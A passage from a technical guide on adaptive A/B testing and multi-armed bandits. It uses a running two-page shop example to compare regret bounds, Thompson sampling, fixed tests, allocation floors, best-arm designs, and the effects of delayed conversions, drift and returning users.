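With rates of 10% and 12%, D is 0.00199, so each unit of ln N requires about 502 visitors to A. For N = 20,000, ln N is 9.9, and the formula gives about 4,970 visitors to A and a loss of 99 sales. The fixed test of 7,680 visitors sends only 3,840 people to A and loses 77 sales, so it appears to beat a bound that applies to every good rule.

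The fixed test isn't a consistent rule, though. The shop chose 3,840 visitors per page to detect a gap of 2 percentage points. If the true rates were 10% and 10.1%, the worse page would be ahead at the end of the test in about 44% of runs, and the shop would keep it however many visitors came later. Any rule that stops learning after a set number of visitors has some fixed chance of settling on the wrong page for good, so its average regret eventually grows linearly with the number of visitors.

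The bound is also asymptotic, and 20,000 visitors may be far too few for it to apply. For rates of 10% and 10.1%, the same formula gives 1.8 million visitors on A, which is impossible with only 20,000 in total. Garivier and colleagues describe three phases of regret. At first a rule has almost no information and splits users nearly evenly, so regret grows almost linearly. A transition follows as differences become visible, and then regret grows logarithmically. They also proved a minimum for how many users a rule sends to the worse option in the first phase. For the shop, any rule that always gives the better page at least half the visitors on average, whichever page that is, must send at least about a quarter of the first 63 visitors to A. In their simulations the nearly even phase lasted longer than the theorem guarantees.

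Thompson sampling's regret can stay below the Lai–Robbins "lower bound" for a long time. Garivier and colleagues simulated it on six variants with rates between 0.5% and 5%, and its regret would have reached the Lai–Robbins line only at an extremely large horizon. Kaufmann and colleagues ran 50,000 simulated trials with ten variants, a best rate of 10% and a horizon of 20,000. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of the rules they compared, and the average regret of the better rules was close to the line and sometimes below it. This is partly because the exact bound subtracts a term of order ln ln N from that line, which is negligible in the limit but large at the horizons companies work with.

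At ten million visitors the comparison between the fixed test and the bound reverses.

| Rule | Visitors to A by 20,000 | Sales lost | Visitors to A by 10 million | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent even split | 10,000 | 200 | 5,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Test on 7,680, then the page that sold more | 3,870 | 77 | 29,300 | 590 |
| Lai–Robbins formula | 4,970 | 99 | 8,090 | 162 |

The formula's exposure grows by only 63% while the number of visitors grows 500-fold. The fixed test picks the wrong page about once in 390 runs. That hardly matters when 12,320 visitors remain, but when almost ten million remain, each wrong pick loses about 200,000 sales. If the shop keeps A whenever the result falls short of significance, which happens one time in five, its average loss at ten million is about 40,000 sales. A longer test could lower these losses, but the right length depends on the gap between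 the pages, which the test is meant to measure.

### Finite, sublinear and linear exposure

Regret seems to grow more slowly than logarithmically under some rules. In *To Study Properties of a Known Procedure in Adaptive Sequential Sampling Design*, Kundu, Jha and Bhandari (2024) studied the rule that gives each treatment a small starting sample and then always assigns the one with the better average. They proved that the number of patients on the less-used treatment stays finite however long the trial runs, and that its average stays below a fixed limit. In their simulation with success rates of 50% and 20%, that number averaged 15.7 with 200 patients and 16.6 with 3,500.

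The treatment given to fewer patients is the worse one only if the rule has settled on the right treatment. In those two simulations it did so in about 97% of runs, and this share did not improve with more patients. In the other 3%, nearly everyone received the worse treatment, so the average number of patients on the worse treatment keeps growing with the size of the trial. Including those runs raises that average from about 20 to nearly 120. The Lai–Robbins bound implies this growth. Finite exposure to the worse treatment falls below the bound's logarithmic rate, so a rule that achieves it in most runs has to fail in some others.

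The shop's risk would be higher because its gap is smaller. Suppose it gives each page 500 visitors and then always serves the leader. In about 7% of runs, fewer than 10% of B's first 500 visitors buy, and B can then stay behind A for good. Each such run loses up to 380 sales.

Kundu, Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure to Inferior Treatments*, asked whether exposure to the inferior treatment stays finite when the allocation rule randomises. Clinical trials randomise because an investigator who can predict the next assignment may change whom they enrol. The paper covers rules that assign the treatment currently ahead with a probability that rises smoothly with its lead. One such rule sets this probability to Φ(lead/c), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and c controls how random the choice is.

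Under any fixed curve of this kind, the number of users who get the worse variant grows linearly with traffic. As data accumulate, the observed lead settles at the true gap Δ, so the chance that the next user gets the worse variant settles at Φ(−Δ/c), which is above zero however small c is. With c equal to the shop's gap of 2 points, A would keep 16% of all visitors, or about 3,200 people by visitor 20,000 and 1.6 million by visitor ten million.

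The remedy that Kundu and colleagues propose is to shrink c as the data come in, which they call annealing. Once the averages are in the right order, the outcome depends on the chances that each future user gets the worse variant, added up over all those users:

- If the total is finite, only finitely many more users see the worse variant.
- If the total is infinite but the average chance falls to zero, exposure is sublinear. It keeps growing but becomes a vanishing share of the traffic.
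- If the average chance stays above zero, exposure is linear.

For the schedule c = γ/√(ln n), where n is the number of users so far, exposure changes from finite to infinite as γ rises past Δ/√2. To keep it finite, the shop would need a γ below 1.4 percentage points, a limit it could calculate only if it already knew the gap. If c shrinks too quickly, the rule can also commit to the wrong page before the averages are reliable, as it can when it always serves the leader.

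Kundu and colleagues guard against this by assigning some users by coin flip, less and less often over time. If user n is assigned this way with probability 1/√n, data keep coming in on both variants, and the rule is certain to find the better one in the long run. The flips send about √N of the first N users to the worse variant. For the shop, that is about 140 of the first 20,000 visitors and 3,200 of the first ten million, plus everyone who sees A before the averages settle.

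Annealing needs extra care with three or more variants. If each variant's share depends on how many of the others it beats, shrinking c sends only two thirds of users to the best of three variants and one third to the second best. Kundu and colleagues fix this by multiplying a variant's chances of beating each of the others instead of adding them, so a clear loss to any one of them reduces its share to almost nothing.

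Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. Its probability of showing A falls towards zero without a preset schedule, and Kaufmann and colleagues proved that exposure to A grows in proportion to ln N.

### The price of an allocation floor

Many experimenters add an allocation floor, a minimum assignment probability that every variant keeps throughout the test. A floor makes it easier to estimate how much the variants differ, and it lets the shop notice if a losing page improves. But it also makes exposure to losing variants grow linearly with the number of users instead of sublinearly. Kundu and colleagues proved that if the probability of assigning the worse variant settles at some value q above zero, that variant's share of users settles at q too.

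With two variants, a floor f loses at least f × Δ × N sales. A 10% floor sends at least 2,000 of the shop's 20,000 visitors to A, which loses at least 40 sales. With ten million visitors, it loses at least 20,000 sales, over a hundred times the Lai–Robbins figure. With a 1% floor, these minimum losses are a tenth as large.

At the shop's scale, the floor adds fewer than 40 lost sales, because Thompson sampling would send many of those 2,000 visitors to A anyway. In the hand-worked run from the last section, A's share first drops below 10% in the third batch, at 9.6%. If the floor holds it at 10% from then on, A receives 500 + 160 + 18 × 100 = 2,460 visitors and the shop loses about 49 sales. Luck would push the average somewhat higher. That is still well below the 77 sales lost in the fixed test, so a floor is reasonable when the horizon is short. On a long horizon, the shop can end the floor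 along with the test or let it shrink over time, like the coin flips above.

### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees cover average regret over many hypothetical repetitions of the experiment, but the shop runs it only once. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) proved that rules tuned to reach the Lai–Robbins rate necessarily have a very heavy-tailed regret distribution. Its tail is like that of a truncated Cauchy distribution, so a loss ten times as large is only about ten times less likely. The tail is heavy for the same reason the rules are efficient. They collect barely enough data on each variant to keep disastrous mistakes rare, and when one happens, it affects most of the remaining users. Exploring more makes the tail thinner but raises the average regret. Fan and Glynn also showed that finely tuned UCB rules can have much higher regret than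 the theory predicts if the assumed reward distribution is even slightly wrong.

The theorems of Agrawal and Goyal assume that each variant's rate never changes, that users' outcomes are independent, and that the algorithm sees each outcome before the next user arrives. A shop breaks the first assumption if its customers buy more in December, and the third if they buy a day after their first visit. The section "Delay, drift and returning users in a live product" covers these cases.

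The shop also can't infer from a low total loss how any particular visitor or group fared. Regret is measured against the best single variant for everyone, so it leaves out any loss from treating everyone alike. In the earlier example with phone and desktop users, showing everyone B has zero regret, although it loses 200 sales among the desktop users. Guarantees for contextual bandits use a stricter benchmark, the best policy in some set, and "Choosing variants by user characteristics" explains them. "Which users bear the cost of exploration" covers how the loss is divided.

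## How many users an adaptive test spares

Thompson sampling shows the worse page to fewer visitors than an even split does. With two variants, there is little evidence that an adaptive test also needs fewer visitors to reach a conclusion. With many variants, both advantages are possible, depending on what counts as a conclusion.

### Why a lopsided split needs a longer test

The shop's fixed test reaches 80% power with 3,840 visitors on each page. The uncertainty about the gap combines the uncertainty about A with the uncertainty about B, so extra data on B cannot fully make up for a shortage of data on A. Power stays at 80% if the numbers of visitors to the two pages, n_A and n_B, satisfy 1/n_A + 1/n_B = 2/3,840. If A gets a constant share f of the visitors, the test needs 1,920 / (f(1 − f)) visitors in total.

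| A's share | Visitors the test needs | Visitors who see A | Sales lost during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,680 | 3,840 | 77 |
| 30% | 9,140 | 2,740 | 55 |
| 20% | 12,000 | 2,400 | 48 |
| 10% | 21,330 | 2,130 | 43 |

A 90/10 split shows the worse page to 1,700 fewer people, but it requires more visitors than the shop will ever get. At least 1,920 people have to see A, no matter how uneven the split is.

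Thompson sampling probably never gets that far. In the batches of 1,000 described earlier, A receives about 900 of the first 3,000 visitors on average. If A's share then falls in inverse proportion to the number of visitors so far, the pattern behind logarithmic regret, A receives roughly 760 more by visitor 20,000, for a total of about 1,700. This total is extrapolated, not simulated. It implies that the shop's estimate of the gap after 20,000 visitors would typically be less precise than the fixed test's estimate after 7,680, even before accounting for the bias that adaptive data can introduce.

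Clinical statisticians have argued about this trade-off for decades. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports views ranging from "Just Say No" to the claim that adaptive designs can beat balanced ones on both efficiency and ethics. In 2011 Korn and Freidlin simulated a moderated version of Thompson's rule and concluded that it gave patients modest benefits or none. In *A historical note*, Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) published a reply that three of them had written at the time but that had missed the journal's four-week deadline for letters.

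The reply argues that a fair comparison holds power equal rather than the number of patients. A design that loses power has to recruit more patients to restore it, and treatment will fail for some of them too. Zhu and colleagues therefore adjusted the size of each simulated trial until its power was 80%, then counted the failures.

| Success rates, control and treatment | Patients: even split | Patients: Thompson-type rule | Patients: Hu–Zhang rule | Failures: even split | Failures: Thompson-type rule | Failures: Hu–Zhang rule |
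|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 35% | 219 | 218 | 210 | 159 | 152 | 150 |
| 30% and 60% | 68 | 70 | 66 | 37.4 | 34.6 | 34.5 |
| 40% and 65% | 97 | 102 | 93 | 46.1 | 43.7 | 42.6 |

The Thompson-type rule assigned just under a third of patients to the control. It reduced failures in all three cases. It needed one fewer patient in the first case, but two and five more in the others. The Hu–Zhang rule, which steers the split towards a target ratio the designer picks, assigned 41–44% of patients to the control and needed 3–4% fewer patients than an even split. An adaptive rule can therefore shorten a two-variant test, but only slightly and only if it keeps the split close to even.

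In a commentary on the reply, Sofía Villar adds that adaptive allocation probably works best alongside early stopping, which Korn and Freidlin left out of their designs. Early stopping can shorten a test much more than changing the split can, but a trial with an even split can also stop early, with suitable thresholds set in advance.

### The test that loses the fewest sales

The shop may not need a statistically significant result. If it wants to sell as much as possible to all 20,000 visitors, it should count the sales lost during the test together with any lost afterwards by keeping the wrong page.

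| Plan | Lost during the test | Expected loss afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,840 visitors per page, ship B only if significant | 77 | 49 | 126 |
| 3,840 per page, ship the page that sold more | 77 | under 1 | 77 |
| 1,450 per page, ship the page that sold more | 29 | 15 | 44 |
| Thompson sampling in batches of 1,000 | | | roughly 35 |

Dropping the significance rule saves 49 sales, and shrinking the test saves another 33. Replacing the short test with Thompson sampling saves perhaps 10 more. Most of the advantage people credit to bandits in a comparison like this comes from the first two changes, which need no adaptive allocation.

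The first saving assumes, as before, that the shop can switch pages at no cost.

A size of 1,450 per page is the best choice only when the gap is exactly 2 points, which the shop doesn't know. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, replace the unknown gap with a prior. They assume that the true average rewards of variants like these follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which a company can estimate from its past tests. Writing s for the standard deviation of one user's reward, and r for s/σ, the number of users per variant that maximises expected profit is

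n = √(N r²/4 + (3r²/4)²) − 3r²/4

Suppose the true conversion rates of the shop's past pages varied by about one percentage point either side of 11%. Then s is 0.313, σ is 0.01, r is about 31, and the formula gives about 1,600 visitors per page. If σ is two points instead, it gives about 940. When the real gap is 2 points, the two tests lose about 44 and 49 sales respectively, so a poor guess at σ makes little difference.

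The formula gives small tests because a small test usually finds the better page when the gap is large, and its frequent mistakes when the gap is small lose few sales. The best size also grows only with the square root of N, whereas the size of a significance test does not depend on N.

Feit and Berman minimise the average loss over the prior distribution of gaps, whereas the N^(2/3) rule in the last section protects against the worst possible gap.

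If the shop is unsure how large the test should be, it should err towards a larger one. At a true gap of 2 points, a test with 950 fewer visitors per page than the best size loses 69 sales, while one with 950 more loses 52.

Feit and Berman tried the method with priors based on 2,101 past website tests, in which click rates averaged 68% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table assumes 100,000 visitors. In the significance-test row, the company ships the version with the better result even if the difference isn't significant, so the row shows only the effect of the larger test size.

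| Plan | Visitors per variant | Chance of shipping the worse page | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random, no test | 0 | 50% | 1,693 |
| Size for a significance test (2% relative lift) | 18,468 | 3.6% | 633 |
| Test and roll | 2,284 | 10.0% | 157 |
| Thompson sampling | | | 21 |

With the small test, a company picks the worse page almost three times as often as with the large one, but loses only a quarter as many clicks. Thompson sampling gets 136 more clicks than the small test, out of nearly 70,000. Feit and Berman conclude that a simple test is an attractive alternative once a company accounts for the work of building an adaptive system.

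The difference from a significance test is much larger for online display advertising, where sales per person are very noisy. In the paper's second example, a significance test able to detect whether an ad pays for itself would need 4.8 million people per group, but the whole campaign has only one million. The profit-maximising test uses 11,391 people per group and makes the wrong choice 6.9% of the time. It loses 0.89% of the sales that would come from knowing the right choice in advance, and Thompson sampling loses 0.29%.

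Those averages don't show the few runs in which a company ships the worse variant after its test and keeps it, whereas Thompson sampling has a chance to recover. The difference between the two methods also grows with the number of variants.

### Fifty emails at Meta

With fifty variants, an even split sends 98% of users to something other than the best.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive test at Meta. People wrote ten versions of a promotional email, and a language model produced forty more. A second model, trained on the results of earlier A/B tests, ranked the drafts and guided their revision. Meta then sent the fifty versions to 5.1 million recipients in three batches, using an even split in the first batch and Thompson sampling in the next two.

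The best AI-written version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one. The ranking model alone would not have identified it, because the version the model ranked first finished 43rd out of 50 in the test.

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the allocation rule by simulating tests in which each email's true open rate was the rate they had observed. Each test used the ten human-written emails and the 30 AI-written emails that the model ranked highest, with 100,000 impressions in three batches. Both even allocation and Thompson sampling ended with a winner in essentially every run, but regret per impression was 0.442 with even allocation and 0.156 with Thompson sampling, where 1 is the average open rate of the human-written emails. Over the whole test, Thompson sampling gained as many more opens than even allocation as 28,600 extra sends of an average human-written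 email would bring.

A "winner" here is any email that beat the best human-written one, and five of the 40 did. The simulation therefore doesn't measure how often each rule found the single best email. Both rules found a winner with high probability after about 10,000 impressions, or 250 per email under an even split, and Thompson sampling was not noticeably faster.

The choice of emails affected the outcome far more than the allocation rule did. When Lee and colleagues included only the model's top ten AI-written emails, none beat the best human-written one, so neither rule could find a better email at any sample size.

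### Designs that aim to pick the best variant

Thompson sampling sends most traffic to the current leader. That is good for sales during the test, but to be sure the leader is best, the shop also needs data on its closest rivals. In the bandit literature, choosing the best variant at the end of a test is called *best-arm identification*. The experimenter either has a fixed number of users and wants the highest chance of a correct choice, or sets the chance of a correct choice and wants to reach it with as few users as possible.

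Exploration sampling, which Kasy and Sautmann (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, modifies Thompson sampling to help choose the best variant to use after the experiment. Thompson sampling gives each variant a share of the next batch equal to p, the current probability that it is the best. Exploration sampling makes the share proportional to p(1 − p). If three pages have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, their shares become 47%, 42% and 11%, so most of the traffic taken from the leader goes to its nearest rival. The leader never gets more than half. In large batches, the shares match those from Thompson sampling with a ban on assigning the same variant twice in a row.

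With two variants, their values of p add up to 1, so p(1 − p) is the same for both. Exploration sampling then splits users 50/50, so it has no advantage over an ordinary A/B test for the shop's choice between A and B.

With more variants, an adaptive test does spare users. Kasy and Sautmann simulated three published experiments in development economics 100,000 times each, using the experiments' success rates and sample sizes. The table shows the results with ten batches. Regret is the average loss per participant, in percentage points of success.

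| Participants | Picks the best: even split | Picks the best: Thompson | Picks the best: exploration sampling | Regret: even split | Regret: Thompson | Regret: exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 93.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 17.8 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| About 1,870 | 74.9% | 80.1% | 82.0% | 12.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| About 2,160 | 52.9% | 58.9% | 59.2% | 7.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

With the same number of participants, Thompson sampling and exploration sampling both chose the best treatment more often than an even split, so either could have matched the even split with fewer participants. Most of the improvement came from using either adaptive rule instead of an even split. Exploration sampling beat Thompson sampling by less than two percentage points in every case, and its regret during the test was higher.

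The results fit Bubeck and colleagues' finding that an even split is hard to beat in very large tests but that reward-seeking rules can choose better in small or moderate-sized ones.

*A Comparison of Methods for Adaptive Experimentation* (Horn and Sloman, 2022) found smaller differences between the methods. It simulated 1,000 participants and three treatments, with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%. Exploration sampling performed much like an even split on most measures, although it was better at ranking all three treatments correctly. With three treatments whose success rates are usually far apart, nearly any method finds the best one, so an adaptive method has little room to improve on an even split. The gains in Kasy and Sautmann's simulations came from harder problems, with more treatments or closer success rates.

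Kasy and Sautmann also used exploration sampling in the field. Precision Agriculture for Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, wanted to find the best way to get rice farmers in one Indian state to complete an enrolment call. It tested six combinations of call time and text-message alert on 10,000 phone numbers, in 17 batches. The most successful method, a 10 a.m. call with a text an hour earlier, was used for 3,931 numbers and had a 19.3% completion rate, while the worst was used for 366. Overall, 18.04% of calls were completed, compared with an estimated 17.15% under an even split, a gain of about 90 calls. The winning method had only a 75% chance of being the best of the six, because two others had completion rates within 1.5 percentage points of its own.

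The theory behind exploration sampling is weaker than the original paper stated. Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, gave a counterexample to the original paper's claim about how fast the expected loss from a wrong final choice shrinks. Kasy and Sautmann (2021) withdrew that claim in a published correction. It is still true that, among rules that end up giving half the users to the best variant, none makes the posterior probability that this variant is best approach 1 faster than exploration sampling does. The counterexample needs more than 10^347 variants, although simpler ones may exist, and the simulations in the table don't depend on the theorem.

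### Designs that aim at precise estimates

The most precise estimates come from dividing users in proportion to the standard deviations of the variants' rewards, as the first section mentioned. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. For K variants with standard deviations σ₁ to σ_K, it reduces the total squared error of the estimates, relative to an even split, by

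1 − (σ₁ + … + σ_K)² / (K × (σ₁² + … + σ_K²))

For the shop's two conversion rates, the saving is 0.16%, or about 12 visitors in a test of 7,680. If the shop measured revenue instead, and revenue per visitor had a standard deviation of $20 on one page and $60 on the other, a 25/75 split would save 20% of visitors.

Lin and colleagues worked out how large an evenly split pilot group must be for estimating the variants' standard deviations. If the pilot is too small, a variant whose users happen to give similar results looks less variable than it is, and then gets too few of the remaining users.

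In one simulation, 500 users saw four variants, one of which had rewards with five times the standard deviation of the others. With a pilot of 8 users, the total squared error was more than double that of an even split. With a pilot of 12, it was 12% smaller than that of an even split, and with a pilot of 28, it was 32% smaller. Knowing the standard deviations exactly would have made it 43% smaller.

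With ten variants and milder differences, the adaptive design needed a pilot of about 80 to beat the even split, and it gained 6.6% with a pilot of 110. When the standard deviations were 3, 3, 3 and 4, it gained at most 1.7%, and needed a pilot of 260 to do so. These thresholds are for normally distributed rewards, so a company with a few very large orders would need a longer pilot to learn how variable its revenue is.

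Neyman allocation can also send most users to the worse variant. When success rates are below 50%, the better variant has the larger standard deviation, so precision and reward favour the same variant. Above 50%, the worse variant has the larger standard deviation, so the two goals conflict. With success rates of 70% and 90%, the most precise split gives 60% of patients the worse treatment. Villar makes this point about Korn and Freidlin's simulations, in which the goals agree in some scenarios and conflict in others. That difference alone can change the verdict on an adaptive design.

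Some rules, such as tempered Thompson sampling, deliberately mix the two goals. Tempered Thompson sampling assigns most users by Thompson sampling and splits the rest evenly. If 20% of users are split evenly between two variants, each variant gets at least 10% of all users, which is the allocation floor from the last section. In Horn and Sloman's simulations, this method was not the best on any single measure, but it did well when an experimenter wanted both low regret and good estimates of every treatment.

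Lin and colleagues recommend shrinking the share of users split evenly as the test goes on. They measure a design by a weighted sum of its estimation error and its regret per user. By that measure, the best fixed allocation gives each worse variant a number of users proportional to N^(2/3), far more than Thompson sampling does in the long run and far fewer than an even split does. One of their rules achieves the same rate by assigning user t by coin flip with probability t^(−1/3) and by Thompson sampling otherwise. For the shop, that probability would be 10% at visitor 1,000 and under 4% at visitor 20,000. The coin flips would send about 550 people to A over the whole horizon, adding at most 11 lost sales.

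A more elaborate rule re-estimates the best allocation after almost every user. In a simulation with eight variants and 1,000 users, its total estimation error was 1.89, compared with 1.79 for an even split, and its regret per user was 1.01, compared with 1.75. The simple coin-flip rule had the lowest regret, at 0.45, but its estimation error was 3.10, so with error and regret weighted equally it did no better than the even split.

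## Delay, drift and returning users in a live product

Live products break the assumptions behind the calculations so far. Results arrive late, conversion rates change, and users come back and affect one another. Many of the resulting errors also distort a fixed split, but an adaptive test also sends more users to whichever variant the error favours.

### Purchases that arrive late

*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which only 35% of conversions came within an hour of the ad and about 13% came more than two weeks later. Until a visitor buys, the shop's records can't show whether they will buy later or never.

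Suppose half of the shop's buyers buy on the day of their visit and half on the next day, and the shop counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a failure. On the first day 500 visitors see each page, and by evening A has 25 sales and B has 30. Thompson sampling gives B a 75% chance of being better, so B gets 750 of the next day's 1,000 visitors. By the second evening A's rate is 8.3% and B's is 8.4%. B's real lead of two points has almost disappeared from the measured rates, because more of B's visitors are recent and haven't had time to buy. Thompson sampling would then split the third day's visitors almost evenly. Under a fixed split, the delay would lower both rates by the same proportion and leave the comparison fair.

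The simplest remedy is to wait until a set window, such as seven days, has closed before counting a visitor. Vernade and colleagues instead weight each visitor by the fraction of eventual sales that should have appeared by now. In the example, a first-day visitor counts as 1 and a second-day visitor as 0.5, so A's 62.5 expected sales are divided by 625 and B's 105 by 875, which gives the correct rates of 10% and 12%. The correction requires knowing the delay pattern, which can be estimated from past data, and it assumes that the pattern is the same for every variant. If B has a countdown clock that makes people buy sooner without making more of them buy, the correction will overestimate B's rate.

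Waiting for a result before updating a page's visitor and purchase counts doesn't help. Only purchases generate a result, so every page would appear to convert 100% of its visitors.

Wu and Wager proved that unmodified Thompson sampling performs well despite delays, as long as results eventually arrive for everyone. A constant delay adds a term to their regret bound that is proportional to the delay, but it doesn't multiply the other terms. The bound depends on quantiles of the delay, such as the median, so a few extremely late results do little harm.

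Delay also limits how many sales an adaptive test can save. If the shop gets 1,000 visitors a day and waits seven days for each result, it has to split the first 7,000 visitors before any results are complete. Showing A to half of them loses 70 sales, almost as many as the 77 lost in the whole fixed test. A news site has much less delay, because readers click on a headline within moments. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) gives an example in which the allocation changes every three minutes.

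### When conversion rates change during the test

Suppose a shop tests two identical pages, A and B, on 10,000 visitors a day. Both pages convert 10% of visitors on the first day and 20% on the second, when a sale begins. The shop splits visitors evenly on the first day but sends 90% of them to B on the second, as Thompson sampling easily might.

| | Visitors to A | Sales on A | A's rate | Visitors to B | Sales on B | B's rate |
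|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Day 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
| Pooled | 6,000 | 700 | 11.7% | 14,000 | 2,300 | 16.4% |

The pooled gap is 4.8 percentage points, more than eight standard errors, although the pages do not differ. B's average is higher because most of B's visitors came on the good day, an example of Simpson's paradox. Thompson sampling usually keeps pooled totals, so on the third day it would send essentially everyone to B.

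Comparing the pages within each day removes the apparent difference, since their rates are equal on both days. For a single figure, the shop can average each page's daily rates, weighting each day by its total traffic, which gives 15% for both pages. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) calls the corresponding total the cumulative gain, meaning the reward a variant would have earned if it had received all the traffic. The paper estimates it with inverse probability weighting, which the next section explains.

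Falling rates have the opposite effect and make the current leader look worse relative to the other page. If both pages had converted 5% on the second day, the pooled rates would be 9.2% for A and 6.8% for B, and Thompson sampling would shift traffic back to A. A fixed split avoids both errors because each page gets the same mix of days.

Fiez and colleagues saw this happen in marketing tests at Amazon. They gave half of the traffic to Thompson sampling and half to a rule that splits users evenly among the variants still in contention. In one test, Thompson sampling ended up sending nearly all its users to a variant that the even-split rule had dropped as inferior after two weeks. All the variants had improved at about the time Thompson sampling began to favour that one, so its average rose while the averages of the variants it rarely showed stayed low. In a second test, Thompson sampling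 favoured the variant with the lowest estimated cumulative gain, and an ordinary significance test on its data would have declared that variant the winner midway through. Fiez and colleagues picked these examples from dozens of tests, so we can't tell from them how often Thompson sampling fails this badly.

A larger comparison suggests that the problem is common. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) simulated 241 settings based on 78 real experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS, each with ten batches of 100 users. Top-two Thompson sampling, a version designed to find the best variant, beat an even split in only 51.8% of settings. The paper's method, which plans its allocations by optimisation, did so in 60.5%. *AExGym* (2024), using the same ASOS data, found that bandits that ignored time did much worse than an even split.

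One remedy is the even-handed rule from the Amazon tests. Each day it splits traffic equally among the remaining variants, and it drops a variant once a confidence interval on the cumulative gain shows it is behind. The interval stays valid however often the experimenter checks it. In one live test the rule dropped two very poor variants after three days, and nearly 90% of the test's traffic went to the other two. In a simulation based on a past test, its regret was almost as low as Thompson sampling's, and it identified the best variant sooner than the other rules did. The rule never brings back a dropped variant. Fiez and colleagues justify this by noting that in their data the daily rates moved a great deal but the gaps between variants were fairly stable.

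In *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, Qin and Russo (2022) modify Thompson sampling to model how each variant performs under different conditions, such as days of the week. Their version allocates users by the probability that a variant is best over the whole population of conditions. In a simulated week with 100 users a day, both this version and an even split ended with a nearly optimal choice, but this version had less regret during the test. Ordinary Thompson sampling did not gather enough information to choose well. A test should cover at least one full week, because no method can learn how a page performs on Sundays before a Sunday arrives.

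A simpler approach works when a busy day or a sale affects every variant alike. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling to Control for Time-Varying Effect* (2020) bases allocation on odds ratios between variants to remove effects they all share within a batch.

### Discounting old data

Sometimes the best variant really does change, for example when a headline goes stale. A rule then has to forget old results. Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, do this by multiplying every variant's counts of successes and failures by a factor γ, slightly below 1, after each user. With S for a variant's successes, F for its failures and r for the new result (1 or 0), the update is

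S → γS + r and F → γF + (1 − r) for the variant shown

S → γS and F → γF for all the others

With γ = 0.999, the counts hold at most the equivalent of about 1,000 users. Suppose A has 50 sales from 500 visitors, and the next 1,000 visitors all see B. A's counts shrink by 63%, to about 18 sales and 166 failures. Its estimated rate is still 10%, but the standard deviation has grown from 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points, so A has a better chance of being shown again. Raj and Kalyani point out that an earlier method, which discounted only the variant being shown, can miss an improvement in a neglected variant because that variant's posterior doesn't widen.

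Forgetting old data reduces sales when nothing changes. With a memory of 1,000 visitors, the evidence for B would typically never get stronger than it was after the shop's first batch, when B had an 84% chance of being better. At least 16% of visitors would keep seeing A, and the shop would lose at least 64 sales over 20,000 visitors, compared with roughly 35 for ordinary Thompson sampling.

Discounting also doesn't remove the false difference between pooled rates. If the first day's results count half as much as the second day's, the two identical pages have pooled rates of 12.9% and 17.8%, a slightly wider gap than without discounting.

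### Returning users and novelty

A customer who sees page A on Monday may come back and buy on Thursday. If the shop chooses a page anew on each visit, the customer may see B on Thursday, and B gets the credit for a sale that A helped to make. The customer also has to deal with a checkout that keeps changing. Choosing anew on each visit suits brief, separate choices like the video thumbnails in Google's system, where one view has little influence on the next.

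For most products, it is better to keep each person on one variant. A common method converts the user's ID to a number between 0 and 1 and shows A to everyone whose number is below A's share. This works well with a fixed split, but adaptive allocation moves the threshold. If A's share drops from 50% to 16%, 34 of every 100 returning customers switch from A to B. To prevent this, the shop can store each person's first assignment and apply new shares only to new customers, but people who started on the worse page then stay there until the test ends.

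Stored assignments can also recreate the drift problem. Regulars are overrepresented among the people who arrive on the first day of a test. In the hand-worked run of three batches, 66% of A's visitors come from the first batch, compared with 22% of B's. If regulars buy more often, A will look better than it is. The shop should therefore compare customers who entered the test on the same day.

Repeat visits also carry less information than the same number of visits by different people. If each customer makes m visits and the results of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent visits. With five visits per customer and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 34% larger. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (Liu, 2023) examines this added uncertainty in three sets of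 online retail transactions. If a Thompson sampling system treats every visit as independent, its posterior distributions narrow too quickly. The shop can avoid this by recording one outcome per customer.

Regular customers may also try a new page only because it is new. Suppose A converts 10% of visitors, while B converts 14% of people the first time they see it and 10% after that. After a first batch of 500 visitors per page, B would have 70 sales and A 50. Thompson sampling would put the chance that B is better at 97% and send B nearly all of the second batch, leaving few visitors on A to show that the gap has closed. The effect can also be reversed if regulars are slow at first with an unfamiliar layout.

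The shop can check for a novelty effect by plotting the gap between the pages against the number of days since each customer first saw the test. A gap that shrinks among regulars but stays constant among newcomers suggests novelty. If the shop plans to keep B for years, it should judge B by its later performance, but for a one-week sale, the extra purchases from novelty are worth having.

### When users affect one another

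Standard analyses assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which variant other people see. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) state this assumption for podcast recommendations in *Impatient Bandits* and note that it rules out social network effects. The assumption fails in marketplaces, where users compete for the same goods.

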